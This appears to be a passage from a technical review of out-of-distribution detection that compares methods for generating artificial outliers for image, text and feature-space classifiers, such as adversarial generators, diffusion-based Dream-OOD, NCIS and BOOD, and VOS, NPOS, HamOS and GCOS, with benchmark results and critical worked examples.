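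| Training target and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven test sets | CIFAR-100, Tiny Images as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.0% | 62.9% |
| Reject class, $s_1$ | 2.4% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 24.8% |
| Reject class, $s_2$ | 7.5% | 55.2% | 16.5% | 24.1% |
| Confidence loss, $s_3$ | 9.6% | 54.1% | 15.2% | 26.1% |
| Energy | 10.4% | 65.6% | 18.6% | 30.0% |

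All the targets greatly reduced the average error, and no target was best throughout. Across five combinations of training data and outliers, the average FPR95 was 61% for an ordinary network and between 18% and 20% for the reject class and the confidence loss, whichever score went with them. (That average leaves out the energy penalty.)

With OpenImages as the training outliers, the two $s_1$ methods were worse than an ordinary network at detecting the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100. They learned to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, and evidently grouped the CIFAR-100 images with CIFAR-10. Including the classifier's certainty in the score partly corrected this. Using Tiny Images as the outliers instead helped far more than any change of target. CIFAR-10 was selected from Tiny Images, so those outliers resemble the training data unusually closely.

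By contrast, a network trained on a narrow set of outliers can fail to detect other kinds. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used only images of house numbers as training outliers, the reject-class output detected new house numbers perfectly but accepted every image of uniform noise. A two-class network trained to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise detected the noise perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other kinds of image was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

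Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested a fourth set-up, in which one network has $K$ class outputs and a separate output for real versus artificial, with all layers shared except the last. Sharing layers reduced the average FPR95 of the real-versus-artificial output on CIFAR-10 to 19.6%, from 23.5% for a separate network. This set-up can also use real examples without class labels, and it worked better than the confidence loss when only 10% of the training images had labels.

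For an unknown application, they recommend either a reject class or this shared set-up, with $s_2$ as the score. That seems sensible, because it avoids the coin problem and the classifier's certainty provides some protection when the real outliers differ from the training ones. Their outliers were varied photographs, so the experiments do not test the case that worried Vernekar and colleagues, in which all the artificial outliers lie close to the data. The extrapolation argument is a further reason to prefer a reject class to a confidence loss in that case. A system that must reject inputs at any distance also needs a density model like that of Meinke and Hein, or a separate rule for inputs outside the range of the data, whichever of the three targets it uses.

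## Generating artificial images and text

A network needs artificial outliers whichever target it trains towards, but the samplers that work for tables of measurements do poorly on images. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. If a sampler draws each one uniformly between 0 and 1, neighbouring pixels differ by a third on average, and the mean brightness falls outside 0.48 to 0.52 in only about one image in 8,000. Photographs are smoother and vary far more in mean brightness. A network can therefore tell photographs from noise by comparing adjacent pixels, without learning anything about the objects in them. This is probably why the network that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on noise was no better than guessing on other kinds of image.

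Random sequences of words also rarely resemble real text. If one word in 100 can plausibly follow any given word, the chance that all nine transitions in a random ten-word sequence are plausible is $10^{-18}$. The unfamiliar inputs that a deployed classifier receives are mostly real pictures and sentences, so researchers have turned to generators trained on real examples.

### An adversarial generator

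Lee and colleagues, who proposed the confidence loss, also wanted outliers close to the data. They motivated this with an example of two normally distributed classes in the plane. When they trained on 100 outliers scattered over a box from −50 to 50 on both axes, the network was overconfident near the classes. With 100 outliers from a box of −20 to 20, it was confident only on the classes. More outliers in the larger box would also have fixed the overconfidence, but the number needed in an image space is impractically large.

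Their generator is a modified generative adversarial network, or GAN. An ordinary GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a random vector into an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. Training pits them against each other until the generated images resemble the training data. Lee and colleagues add a term that involves the classifier:

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

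Here $U$ gives every class the same probability and $\beta$ is a weight. The first term is the confidence loss on generated images, which is small where the classifier's output is close to uniform. The other two terms are the usual GAN loss, which penalises images that the discriminator easily classifies as fake. The generator should therefore produce images that are nearly realistic but that the classifier cannot confidently assign to a class.

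Lee and colleagues interpret the first term as a push towards low density, assuming that $p(x)$ is roughly proportional to $e^{\mathrm{KL}(U \| P(\cdot \mid x))}$. This assumption fails for an ordinary classifier. In the two-cluster plane of the first section, the classifier is so confident at the empty point $(10, 0)$ that the formula assigns it a density about nine million times that of the centre of cluster B. The assumption is reasonable only if the classifier already has low confidence outside the data, which is what the generator is supposed to achieve.

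Joint training is meant to get around this circularity. Each round has three steps:

1. Update the discriminator on a batch of real and generated images.
2. Update the generator so that its images fool the discriminator and leave the classifier unsure.
3. Update the classifier on labelled real images and, through the confidence loss, on generated ones.

Lee and colleagues' argument for guaranteed convergence is invalid. It relies on the objective falling at every step, but the discriminator's update raises it.

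They tested the method with a 13-layer network on house numbers and on CIFAR-10. The table gives FPR95, converted from the detection rates in the paper. The "real outliers" column shows results for networks that trained with images from the other dataset as outliers.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Ordinary network | Confidence loss, real outliers | Confidence loss, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
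| House numbers | objects (TinyImageNet) | 51.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| House numbers | scenes (LSUN) | 53.7% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | objects (TinyImageNet) | 86.4% | 90.1% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | scenes (LSUN) | 86.0% | 89.5% | 60.9% |

The generator helped in every row, and classification accuracy stayed within about a point of its original value. Real outliers worked slightly better than the generator for house numbers but did not help for CIFAR-10, where the only outliers in training were house numbers. Samples from an ordinary GAN, without the added term, often helped too, but less. The results are somewhat optimistic because Lee and colleagues tuned the weight $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which a user cannot do without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

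### Outliers on and off the data manifold

Lee and colleagues also plotted a two-cluster example in which their generator's points trace the edge of the data. Vernekar and colleagues object that the classifier in that demonstration had already trained on outliers from a box around the clusters, so it could direct the generator to them. They repeated the experiment without training the classifier on such outliers, using two classes on opposite parts of a sphere in three dimensions. Even after much tuning, the generator's points were close to the data but had little variety and covered only part of its edge. The loss doesn't reward covering the whole edge, so once a generator finds one stretch of convincing, ambiguous images, training doesn't push it to find others.

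Their own generator starts from training images, so it covers at least the surroundings of each one. It relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real images lie near a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. They train a conditional variational autoencoder to find this surface. Its encoder compresses each image to a short code, 8 numbers for handwritten digits, and its decoder turns the code and a class label back into an image. Small changes to the code move the decoded image along the surface.

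The first kind of outlier lies just off the surface:

1. Encode a training image and compute the Jacobian of the decoder, the matrix that gives the change in each pixel for a small change in each code number.
2. Find the directions at right angles to all of its columns. A digit image has 784 pixels and the code has 8 numbers, so there are 776 such directions.
3. Pick a random unit vector that combines them, and move the image along it by a distance drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1.

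The second kind lies on the surface but beyond the edge of the data. Vernekar and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the codes of each class, find the ellipsoid that contains 95% of them, draw points uniformly from its boundary and decode these points into images. The first method mostly changes the image's background, while the second changes the object itself.

Outliers of the first kind are very close to the data. A shift of length 1 spread over 784 pixels changes a typical pixel by 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network that learns to reject such images could also reject a real digit from a slightly noisy camera. The experiments do not include this case.

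A digit network with a reject class, trained on both kinds of outlier, had an FPR95 of 1.6% against handwritten letters, compared with 31.0% for the method of Lee and colleagues and 28.0% for an ordinary network. For a clothing network tested on digits, the three figures were 4.1%, 87.4% and 84.5%. Vernekar and colleagues did not use these OOD sets for tuning. As noted in the previous section, the comparison with Lee and colleagues changes both the training target and the generator, so it does not separate their effects. The large improvement over an ordinary network does not have that ambiguity.

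The 776 directions also give a rough idea of how much computation is needed. The generator would need many random combinations of them to surround one image on every side, and larger images would need more. Vernekar and colleagues say this takes quite a lot of computation, but they found that a few outliers per image were enough in practice. They tested only small greyscale images.

### Steering a diffusion model

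A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Stable Diffusion converts each word of a text prompt into a vector, called a token embedding, and uses these embeddings to guide the removal of noise. Most vectors correspond to no word, but the model still produces an image when one of them replaces the embedding of a class name such as "hen".

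Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, used this to generate outliers. Their method, Dream-OOD, has five steps:

1. Train an image encoder that maps every training image to a vector close to the token embedding of its class name. The vectors of each class then form a compact cluster.
2. For each vector, measure the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all the training vectors. A large distance suggests that the vector is on the edge of the data.
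3. Add Gaussian noise to an edge vector several times, and keep the result that lies farthest from the data by the same measure.
4. Put this vector in the prompt in place of the class name, and let Stable Diffusion generate an image.
5. Train a new classifier on the real images, with an extra loss that separates real from generated images by their energy scores.

The first three steps resemble the edge-and-noise samplers for tables, but operate on embeddings. As the amount of noise increases, images that started from "jellyfish" gradually stop looking like jellyfish, and beyond a certain point they are too remote to help the classifier.

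Du and colleagues compared Dream-OOD with simpler ways to choose the vector, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Dream-OOD had an average FPR95 of 40.3%. Averaging the embeddings of two class names gave 43.4%, and adding noise directly to a class name's embedding gave 45.3%. Prompting with the names of 900 other classes did worst, at 49.9%. The averaged embeddings tended to produce ordinary pictures of a known class rather than mixtures of two classes.

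In *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) see two weaknesses in Dream-OOD. Its encoder is separate from the diffusion model, so a vector that is unusual for the encoder may still make Stable Diffusion generate a normal member of the class, and vice versa. The encoder's training also favours a round cluster for each class, but there is no evidence that embeddings producing normal images have that shape.

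Their method, NCIS, replaces both parts. To embed a training image, it starts from the class name's embedding and adjusts it so that the diffusion model gets better at removing noise from that image. It stops after three adjustments, which keeps the result near the starting embedding. An invertible neural network then learns the shape formed by each class's embeddings.

A small example shows what the second network does. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and those of one class lie close to the curve $b = a^2$, with $a$ spread evenly between −2 and 2. A normal distribution fitted to them is centred at $(0, 1.33)$, so that point counts as the most typical, although it is about one unit from the nearest embedding. The map $(a, b) \to (a,\, b - a^2)$ straightens the curve, since the second output is close to 0 for every embedding in the class. A normal distribution fits the straightened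 data much better. NCIS draws an unlikely point from this distribution, say $(1, 0.5)$, reverses the map to get $(1, 1.5)$, which is just off the curve, and puts this vector into the prompt.

The learned map preserves volume, so the stretch factor in the change-of-variables formula is 1 everywhere, and a point with low density after the map has equally low density before it. Preserving volume also stops the network from getting outputs near zero by shrinking the whole space. Doorenbos and colleagues control how unusual the outliers are by adding a constant $\lambda$ to every variance. If $b - a^2$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $a$ has one of 1.15, then $\lambda = 0.25$ raises them to 0.51 and 1.26, so the samples move well off the curve but only slightly farther along it.

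Doorenbos and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection on both benchmarks that Du and colleagues used. They also found that outlier synthesis is biased towards low-level image statistics, and they reduced this bias by altering the training images.

### Crossing a class boundary

*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the encoder of Dream-OOD but chooses the vectors differently. It moves each training image's vector in small steps that increase the classification loss and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. The vectors with the lowest counts are closest to a boundary between classes. The method moves these across the boundary, continues for a fixed number of steps, and uses Stable Diffusion to turn the results into images.

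Inputs near a boundary between two known classes are ambiguous but not necessarily novel. In the two-cluster plane, a point at $(0.25, 0)$ crosses the boundary after three steps of 0.1 and ends at $(-0.05, 0)$. The density there is still 27% of the peak, so the "outlier" is an ordinary point that is hard to classify. The encoder's training encourages compact clusters with wide gaps between them, which reduces this problem. The number of extra steps still has to be right, because too many would carry the vector into the neighbouring class.

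The table shows the average FPR95 for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. The second row shows the result of the best method without artificial outliers for each dataset, so the method may differ between the two.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, highest class probability | 80.2% | 48.1% |
| Best method without artificial outliers | 65.7% | 41.2% |
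| Adversarial generator of Lee and colleagues | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 38.8% |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 35.4% |

In these tests, training with outliers from the adversarial generator worked worse than training without outliers. It also reduced classification accuracy from 79.0% to 70.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 87.6% to 79.5% on ImageNet-100. The two diffusion methods changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

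On CIFAR-100, BOOD had a much lower FPR95 than Dream-OOD on several test sets. It fell from 58.8% to 5.4% on house numbers and from 46.6% to 5.1% on textures. On ImageNet-100 the advantage was small. Both diffusion methods accepted more than half of the texture photographs there, while a method that only measures the distance to the nearest training features accepted 13%. The evidence for diffusion models therefore comes largely from CIFAR-100, where the test sets consist of house numbers, scenes and textures. These are far from CIFAR-100's animals and objects, so the results are weak evidence of performance on near-OOD inputs.

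Du and colleagues also compared their outliers with 300,000 real images. The real images gave a worse FPR95 (54.3%, against 40.3% for Dream-OOD) but a slightly better AUROC (0.913, against 0.902). Dream-OOD used only a third as many images, but its outliers draw on the 5 billion captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion as well as on the classifier's own training data.

### The cost of generating images

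Dream-OOD generates 1,000 images per class, or 100,000 in total. At 50 denoising steps per image, a common setting, that takes five million passes through the diffusion model. NCIS also has to embed the training images, and each adjustment requires calculating gradients through the diffusion model. Three adjustments for each of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images would take 150,000 of these calculations. BOOD still has to generate images, but its search for the boundary takes comparatively little computation because it needs only the similarity between a vector and 100 class embeddings. Liao and colleagues describe the method as more efficient to train than earlier ones.

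This work happens once, before or during training, so it doesn't slow the classifier down in use. The improvement over outliers that take less computation to produce is sometimes modest. In tests by Du and colleagues, a method that samples vectors in feature space without generating images had an average FPR95 of 46.7% on CIFAR-100 and 44.0% on ImageNet-100, five or six points higher than Dream-OOD's. An advantage of generated images is that a person can look at them and see what the classifier is learning to reject.

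### Outliers in street scenes

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and assigns each one a class. During training it treats everything without a label as background, so it learns to ignore unfamiliar objects. Scoring the boxes cannot reveal an unfamiliar object if the detector never draws a box around it. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) therefore inserts artificial objects into street scenes and trains the detector to find them as an additional class.

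Their method, SynOE-OD, works as follows:

1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street scene. The resulting list has 90 entries, from "alligator" to "vacuum cleaner", and about two thirds are animals.
2. Choose a known object such as a car, or a free patch of road, and have Stable Diffusion paint one of the listed objects there.
3. Show the edited patch to Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. If it finds the new object, use its box as the label. If it finds nothing, discard the label. If it finds the original kind of object, restore the original pixels and label.
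4. Fine-tune a detector on the edited scenes, with one class more than before.

The main training set has 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 artificial ones. Ilyas and colleagues measured average precision (AP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms, and averaged it over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the box fits the object. With the best of three detectors on each test set, SynOE-OD scored 57.6% on RoadObstacle, 29.4% on RoadAnomaly and 39.2% on Fishyscapes. The strongest earlier method, which uses text descriptions of possible obstacles and no special training, scored 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%.

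ChatGPT proposed the list without reference to the test sets, but 20 of the 90 entries occur in them. To see how much this overlap helped, Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and trained again. With the smallest detector, AP fell by at most 1.5 points. Removing 20 entries that occur in no test set lowered AP by up to 0.5 points, and differences this small are comparable to the variation between training runs. With a larger detector, AP on a fourth test set, LostAndFound, fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the overlapping entries and to 25.1% without the other 20. Variety in the list therefore seems to matter more than overlap with the test sets. The test is a little lenient, since around 50 animals remained in the list after the overlapping ones were removed, and training on goats and antelopes partly prepares a detector for sheep.

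The proportion of edited images determines the trade-off between unfamiliar and known objects. Here the number of images stays the same, and the first column gives the share of inserted-outlier images that Ilyas and colleagues kept.

| Edited images kept | Known objects | LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly | RoadObstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 12.0 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 29.9 | 26.1 | 46.4 |
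| 50% | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| 70% | 39.2 | 31.0 | 25.5 | 48.1 |
| 100% | 38.7 | 32.2 | 26.0 | 48.7 |

Using a quarter of the edited images gives most of the benefit with almost no loss in AP. Part of the loss from using more of them occurs because every car or bicycle that the method paints over is one fewer training example. AP dropped by 3.5 points for bicycles, which are rare and often replaced, but by only 0.7 for buses, which are even rarer and never replaced.

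Wrong labels hurt detection more than any change to the list. Stable Diffusion was supposed to replace 9,952 cars with other objects, but it replaced 1,307 of them with another car. Without the check in step 3, the detector would learn to classify these cars as unfamiliar objects. Restoring them raised AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. In another test, Ilyas and colleagues left 2,741 artificial objects in the pictures without labels, so the detector learned to treat them as background, and AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0%. The fit of the boxes mattered most. AP on RoadObstacle was 1.3% when the outlier labels kept the boxes of the replaced objects, compared with 46.9% when the boxes were corrected.

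### Negatives for text classifiers

Suppose a bank's classifier sorts customer messages into "lost card", "failed transfer" and "change of address". Shuffling the words of real messages is the textual equivalent of shuffling columns in a table. A classifier that only counts words can't distinguish a shuffled message from the original, and one that considers word order can reject it for its grammar alone. Neither classifier learns to reject a fluent question about mortgages.

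A language model can write that question if it is given the known classes and told to write messages that a customer might plausibly send but that belong to none of them. Asking for related topics, such as a damaged card, should produce near-OOD negatives, and asking for unrelated ones, such as a recipe, should produce far-OOD negatives. Ilyas and colleagues did something close to this when they asked ChatGPT for unusual objects, but here the model writes the whole input.

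The errors they measured can also occur here. A model may generate "The machine swallowed my card" as a negative although the bank would file it under "lost card", just as some cars were replaced with other cars. A second model, or a person, can compare each message with the definitions of the known classes and discard or relabel the doubtful ones. Generating a short message takes far less computation than generating a photograph, so there is less reason to skip this check. A long list of topics probably matters too, since a model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to return to the same few ideas. How much these negatives improve rejection depends on how customers write, and only a test on real unfamiliar messages can measure the improvement.

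## Sampling in a network's feature space

A classifier can also train on artificial outliers that are feature vectors instead of images or sentences. In a typical network, the last layer computes each class score as a linear function of the features. WideResNet-40-2, which researchers often train on CIFAR-10, turns an image's 3,072 pixel values into 128 features, so a sampler can draw vectors of 128 numbers and pass them straight to the last layer.

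Feature space has far fewer dimensions than pixel space, though still too many to cover by uniform sampling. Training the classifier also makes sampling easier. Two photographs of hens may share few pixel values, but a trained network gives them similar features, so each class forms a cluster with gaps around it.

The disadvantage is that a sampled vector may not correspond to any possible input. In networks of this type, each feature is an average of ReLU outputs, so it can't be negative. But if a feature has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation produces negative values 11% of the time. If 128 independent features behaved like this, a sampled vector would have about 14 negative values on average, and fewer than one vector in a million would have none. A detector given the whole vector could then learn to check for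 negative values, just as a network trained on pixel noise can succeed by only comparing adjacent pixels.

### VOS: the tail of a normal distribution

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, introduced virtual outlier synthesis. (Some of them later developed Dream-OOD.) It runs alongside ordinary training:

1. Keep a queue of recent feature vectors for each class, 1,000 per class in their object-detection experiments.
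2. Fit a normal distribution to each class. Every class has its own mean, but all share one covariance matrix.
3. Draw 10,000 vectors from each class's distribution and keep the one with the lowest density.
4. Add a penalty to the classification loss so that the energy score becomes low for real examples and high for the vectors from step 3.

The energy penalty described earlier has two margins that a user must set. VOS replaces them with a small network $\phi$ that turns the energy $E$ into a probability,

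$$P(\text{real} \mid v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\phi(E(v))}}$$

and trains it with the usual two-class cross-entropy.

Whether step 3 produces extreme vectors depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, half of all real examples lie within 1.2 standard deviations of the class mean, and the most remote of 10,000 draws lies at about 4.3. In 128 dimensions, real examples typically lie at about 11.3 standard deviations and the most remote draw at about 14. If the fitted distribution is right, the outlier in 128 dimensions is only 24% farther out than an ordinary example, and the excess is spread over all the dimensions.

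The sampled vectors enter the network after its earlier layers, so the penalty on them directly adjusts only the last layer and $\phi$. The penalty on real examples trains the earlier layers to produce features with low energy.

Du and colleagues tested several sources of outliers on an object detector trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. The unfamiliar objects came from another collection, MS-COCO.

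| Source of artificial outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Random vectors unrelated to the data | 86.0% |
| Images from an adversarial generator | 83.7% |
| None (energy score only) | 83.7% |
| Background boxes proposed by the detector, best variant | 77.3% |
| Real features plus fixed noise | 68.0% |
| Blends of two training objects, best variant | 64.0% |

Random vectors gave almost half the improvement that VOS did, without any model of the classes. Three sources of outliers did much worse than using no outliers. Du and colleagues suggest that the background boxes are too similar to the real data, and the same could be true of the noisy features.

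They also trained a reject class on the VOS outliers. Its FPR95 was 65.3%, compared with 47.5% for the energy penalty, and the detector became slightly worse at finding known objects. A reject class did well in the image experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues, so the results vary by setting. Training with real photographs as outliers and a confidence loss gave an AUROC of 90.2%, slightly better than VOS.

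On CIFAR-10, VOS had an average FPR95 of 24.9% over six sets of unfamiliar images. With the same type of network, the energy score alone had 33.0%, the best method that used no artificial outliers had 27.3%, and an adversarial generator had 37.3%. VOS left classification accuracy almost unchanged.

### NPOS: nearest neighbours instead of a normal distribution

A normal distribution poorly fits a class whose features follow a curve, like the one in the previous section. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) avoids fitting a distribution. Its method, NPOS, runs the same nearest-neighbour search as Dream-OOD, but on the classifier's own features. It adds noise to vectors on the edge of the data and keeps the results that lie farthest out.

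The method approximates an unusual reference distribution, namely the data density $p$ itself, restricted to the region where it is below a cut-off. Suppose that region holds 5% of the data. The reference density is then $20p$ inside the region and zero elsewhere. With equal numbers of real and artificial points, the density-ratio identity gives

$$P(\text{real} \mid x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + 20\,p(x)} = \frac{1}{21}$$

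everywhere in the low-density region and 1 everywhere else. The ideal boundary therefore follows the cut-off exactly, and changing the number of outliers doesn't move it unless they become fewer than one for every 20 real points. With uniform sampling, by contrast, the number of outliers determines the boundary.

The practical version is less exact because noise around an edge vector can point inwards or towards another cluster. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS in a classifier that learns new classes over time, notes that some of the "outliers" can lie among the training samples. Tao and colleagues found that performance was stable with moderate noise but fell when the noise was very large, and they attribute the drop to the same kind of overlap.

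NPOS trains a small network to separate real vectors from artificial outliers. The final detector uses the highest class probability instead of this network, so the outliers can help only by changing how the earlier layers represent the data. NPOS also replaces the usual classification loss with one that pulls each example towards a central vector for its class. Tao and colleagues tested both changes on ImageNet-100, starting from CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and captions. The table shows the average FPR95.

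| Outliers | Usual classification loss | Loss that compacts the classes |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| NPOS | 17.9% | 5.8% |

With the usual loss, NPOS had 17.9%, only about one point better than VOS and the same as a detector that uses no artificial outliers and measures the distance to the nearest training features. With the compacting loss, NPOS improved to 5.8% and its advantage over VOS grew to nine points. The sampler seems to need compact clusters to work well. The comparison lacks a nearest-neighbour detector trained with the compacting loss alone, so it does not show how much of the improvement would have occurred without artificial outliers.

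On the full ImageNet dataset with 1,000 classes, the gain was smaller. NPOS had an FPR95 of 37.9%, compared with 42.2% for the nearest-neighbour detector, but their AUROCs were nearly equal (91.2% and 91.0%). The nearest-neighbour detector did better on two of the four test sets, both consisting of scenes.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo: moving away from the gaps between classes

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that VOS and NPOS produce outliers with little variety. Their method, HamOS, simulates a particle that starts between two classes and moves away from both. A small extra network first maps the features onto a sphere of radius 1. The procedure is then:

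1. For each class, find the nearest other classes and place a starting point midway between the class and each of these neighbours.
2. Define the particle's potential energy as $-\log D$, where $D$ averages its distances to the $k$-th nearest example of each of the two classes. The energy falls as the particle moves away from them.
3. Give the particle a random push and follow its path over the sphere for a few small steps.
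4. Compare the total energy before and after the move. Accept the new position if the total has not risen, and with probability $e^{-\Delta}$ if it has risen by $\Delta$. Reject it in any case if the estimated density of some class there is much higher than at the starting point.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from the current position, and use the positions after each round as outliers.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo normally runs until its samples follow a target distribution, here one with density proportional to $D$. Running it that long would not help much here. If two tight clusters lie 90 degrees apart on the sphere, $D$ is 0.77 at the midpoint and at most 1.85 anywhere, so the target density varies by a factor of only 2.4, and after a long run the samples would be spread almost evenly over the sphere. Li and Zhang say the samples need not converge to the target. They want the path, which begins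 in the gap between two classes and gradually leaves it, so the outliers range from subtle to obvious.

Training uses the ordinary classification loss, a loss that makes the classes compact, and a loss on the outliers. Li and Zhang print the outlier loss as the average log-probability of the known classes, which is the confidence loss with its sign reversed. With two classes, this equals −0.69 for even probabilities and −2.3 for probabilities of 99% and 1%, so minimising it, as training does, would make the network more confident about outliers. The sign is probably a misprint, because this is the opposite of their stated aim.

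### GCOS: directions in which a class hardly varies

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS), look for outliers in the directions in which a class varies least. They reason that a small move in such a direction produces an unlikely vector that is still close to the centre of the class. GCOS requires choosing the direction and distance of the move.

To find a direction, the sampler applies principal component analysis to the recent features of each class, which gives perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and the variance $\lambda_i$ of the data along each. The highest-variance directions that together cover 90% of the total variance count as large, and the rest count as small. Outliers lie along the small directions. The sampler can use several of these directions separately or average them into one.

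For the distance, GCOS sets aside part of the training data for calibration. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), it gives every calibration example a score for how far it lies from the centre $\mu$ of its class:

$$S(z) = \sum_i \frac{\big((z - \mu)\cdot v_i\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations along each direction. The paper adds a small constant to each $\lambda_i$ to avoid dividing by zero. The 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores, $q_{95}$ and $q_{99}$, mark the edges of a shell around the class. GCOS finds the distances $\alpha_{\text{inner}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{outer}}$ at which a point moving from $\mu$ along $v$ reaches the two edges, draws $\alpha$ uniformly between them, and returns $\mu + \alpha v$ or $\mu - \alpha v$ at random. The percentiles come from conformal prediction,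 a method for setting thresholds with guaranteed error rates, but the guarantee does not apply here because the network keeps changing during training.

**An example in two dimensions.** Suppose a class has its centre at $(0, 0)$, a variance of 9 horizontally and a variance of 0.25 vertically. The horizontal direction covers 97% of the total variance, so the vertical one is the only small direction. If the features are normally distributed, $q_{95} = 5.99$ and $q_{99} = 9.21$. A vector at height $\alpha$ above the centre has the score $\alpha^2 / 0.25$, so

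$$\alpha_{\text{inner}} = \sqrt{5.99 \times 0.25} = 1.22, \qquad \alpha_{\text{outer}} = \sqrt{9.21 \times 0.25} = 1.52$$

The outliers therefore lie 1.22 to 1.52 units directly above or below the centre. The same shell is 7.3 to 9.1 units from the centre horizontally.

GCOS finds the edges by binary search. If the search for the inner edge starts with the range from 0 to 8, it first tests 4, which has a score of 64 and is too far out. It then tests 2 (a score of 16, too far), 1 (a score of 4, too close) and 1.5 (a score of 9, too far). Each test halves the range, and after 15 tests the error is below 0.0003. Solving a quadratic equation would also work for this score, but the search works for any score that rises steadily with distance. According to Karzanov and Detyniecki, the energy score does not rise steadily with distance early in training, so they use it only in the loss.

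The search covers only one direction, but the sampler sets the sign of the move afterwards. This can place a sample outside the shell, because the centre and the direction come from recent training features while the score comes from the calibration set. If the calibration centre in the example is 0.2 units higher than the training centre, the inner edge above is 1.42 units from the training centre. A vector 1.42 units below the training centre then has a score of 10.5, which is outside the shell.

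The outliers in this example cover little of the shell, because they all lie on two short vertical segments through the centre. The vector $(6, 1.2)$ has a score of 9.8 and is clearly abnormal, but GCOS never generates it, because every outlier starts from the class mean and moves along a small direction.

In many dimensions, an outlier with a score between the 95th and 99th percentiles can be more extreme than that range suggests. With 128 normally distributed features, a typical real vector scores about 128, with a small contribution from every direction, and the shell between those percentiles runs from about 155 to 168. An outlier that moves along a single direction must get its whole score from that direction, which puts it 12.5 to 13 standard deviations out, far beyond any real example. VOS outliers have a slightly higher total score but are only a little unusual in each direction.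 If the features vary little in the chosen direction, the actual distance to a single-direction outlier may still be short, and a last layer that responds weakly to that direction could fail to separate the outlier from real data.

**The loss.** Training compares the energy scores of a real vector $z$ and an outlier $z'$:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \max\{0,\; E(z) - E(z') + m\}$$

The loss is zero once the outlier's energy exceeds the real vector's by the margin $m$. For example, with energies of −6 and −5 and a margin of 2, the loss is 1. GCOS sets $m$ to the difference between the 95th and 50th percentiles of the real energies in the current batch, so the user does not have to choose it. (The paper leaves out the minus sign in the energy when it defines this loss. Without it, training would lower the energy of the outliers.)

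### The results for GCOS

Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that most benchmarks use outliers that are too different from the training data, and they chose four tasks with near-OOD inputs:

- **Coloured digits.** Each digit has a fixed colour in training, and the unfamiliar images pair digits with other colours.
- **Dogs.** The classifier knows ten breeds, and the unfamiliar images show five others, such as Labradors when golden retrievers are known.
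- **MVTec.** The known images show seven kinds of industrial product without defects, and the unfamiliar ones show the same products with defects.
- **Retinas.** The classes are five degrees of diabetic eye damage, and the unfamiliar images show other eye diseases.

The table gives AUROC for each task, followed by FPR95 on MVTec. The first row uses the energy score of a network trained without artificial outliers.

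| Method | Digits | Dogs | MVTec | Retinas | Average | FPR95, MVTec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No artificial outliers | 85.6% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 69.7% | 84.6% | 27.7% |
| VOS | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.4% | 70.5% | 86.2% | 70.8% |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 73.4% | 85.8% | 27.7% |
| NCIS | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 92.0% | 3.1% |
| GCOS | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 93.5% | 23.1% |

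GCOS has the highest average and leads on three of the four tasks, but NCIS, which generates images with a diffusion model, does better on MVTec. VOS nearly solved the dog task, but on MVTec it raised the share of defective products that the system accepts from 27.7% to 70.8%. Artificial outliers can evidently make a detector much worse, and the average over the four tasks does not show this.

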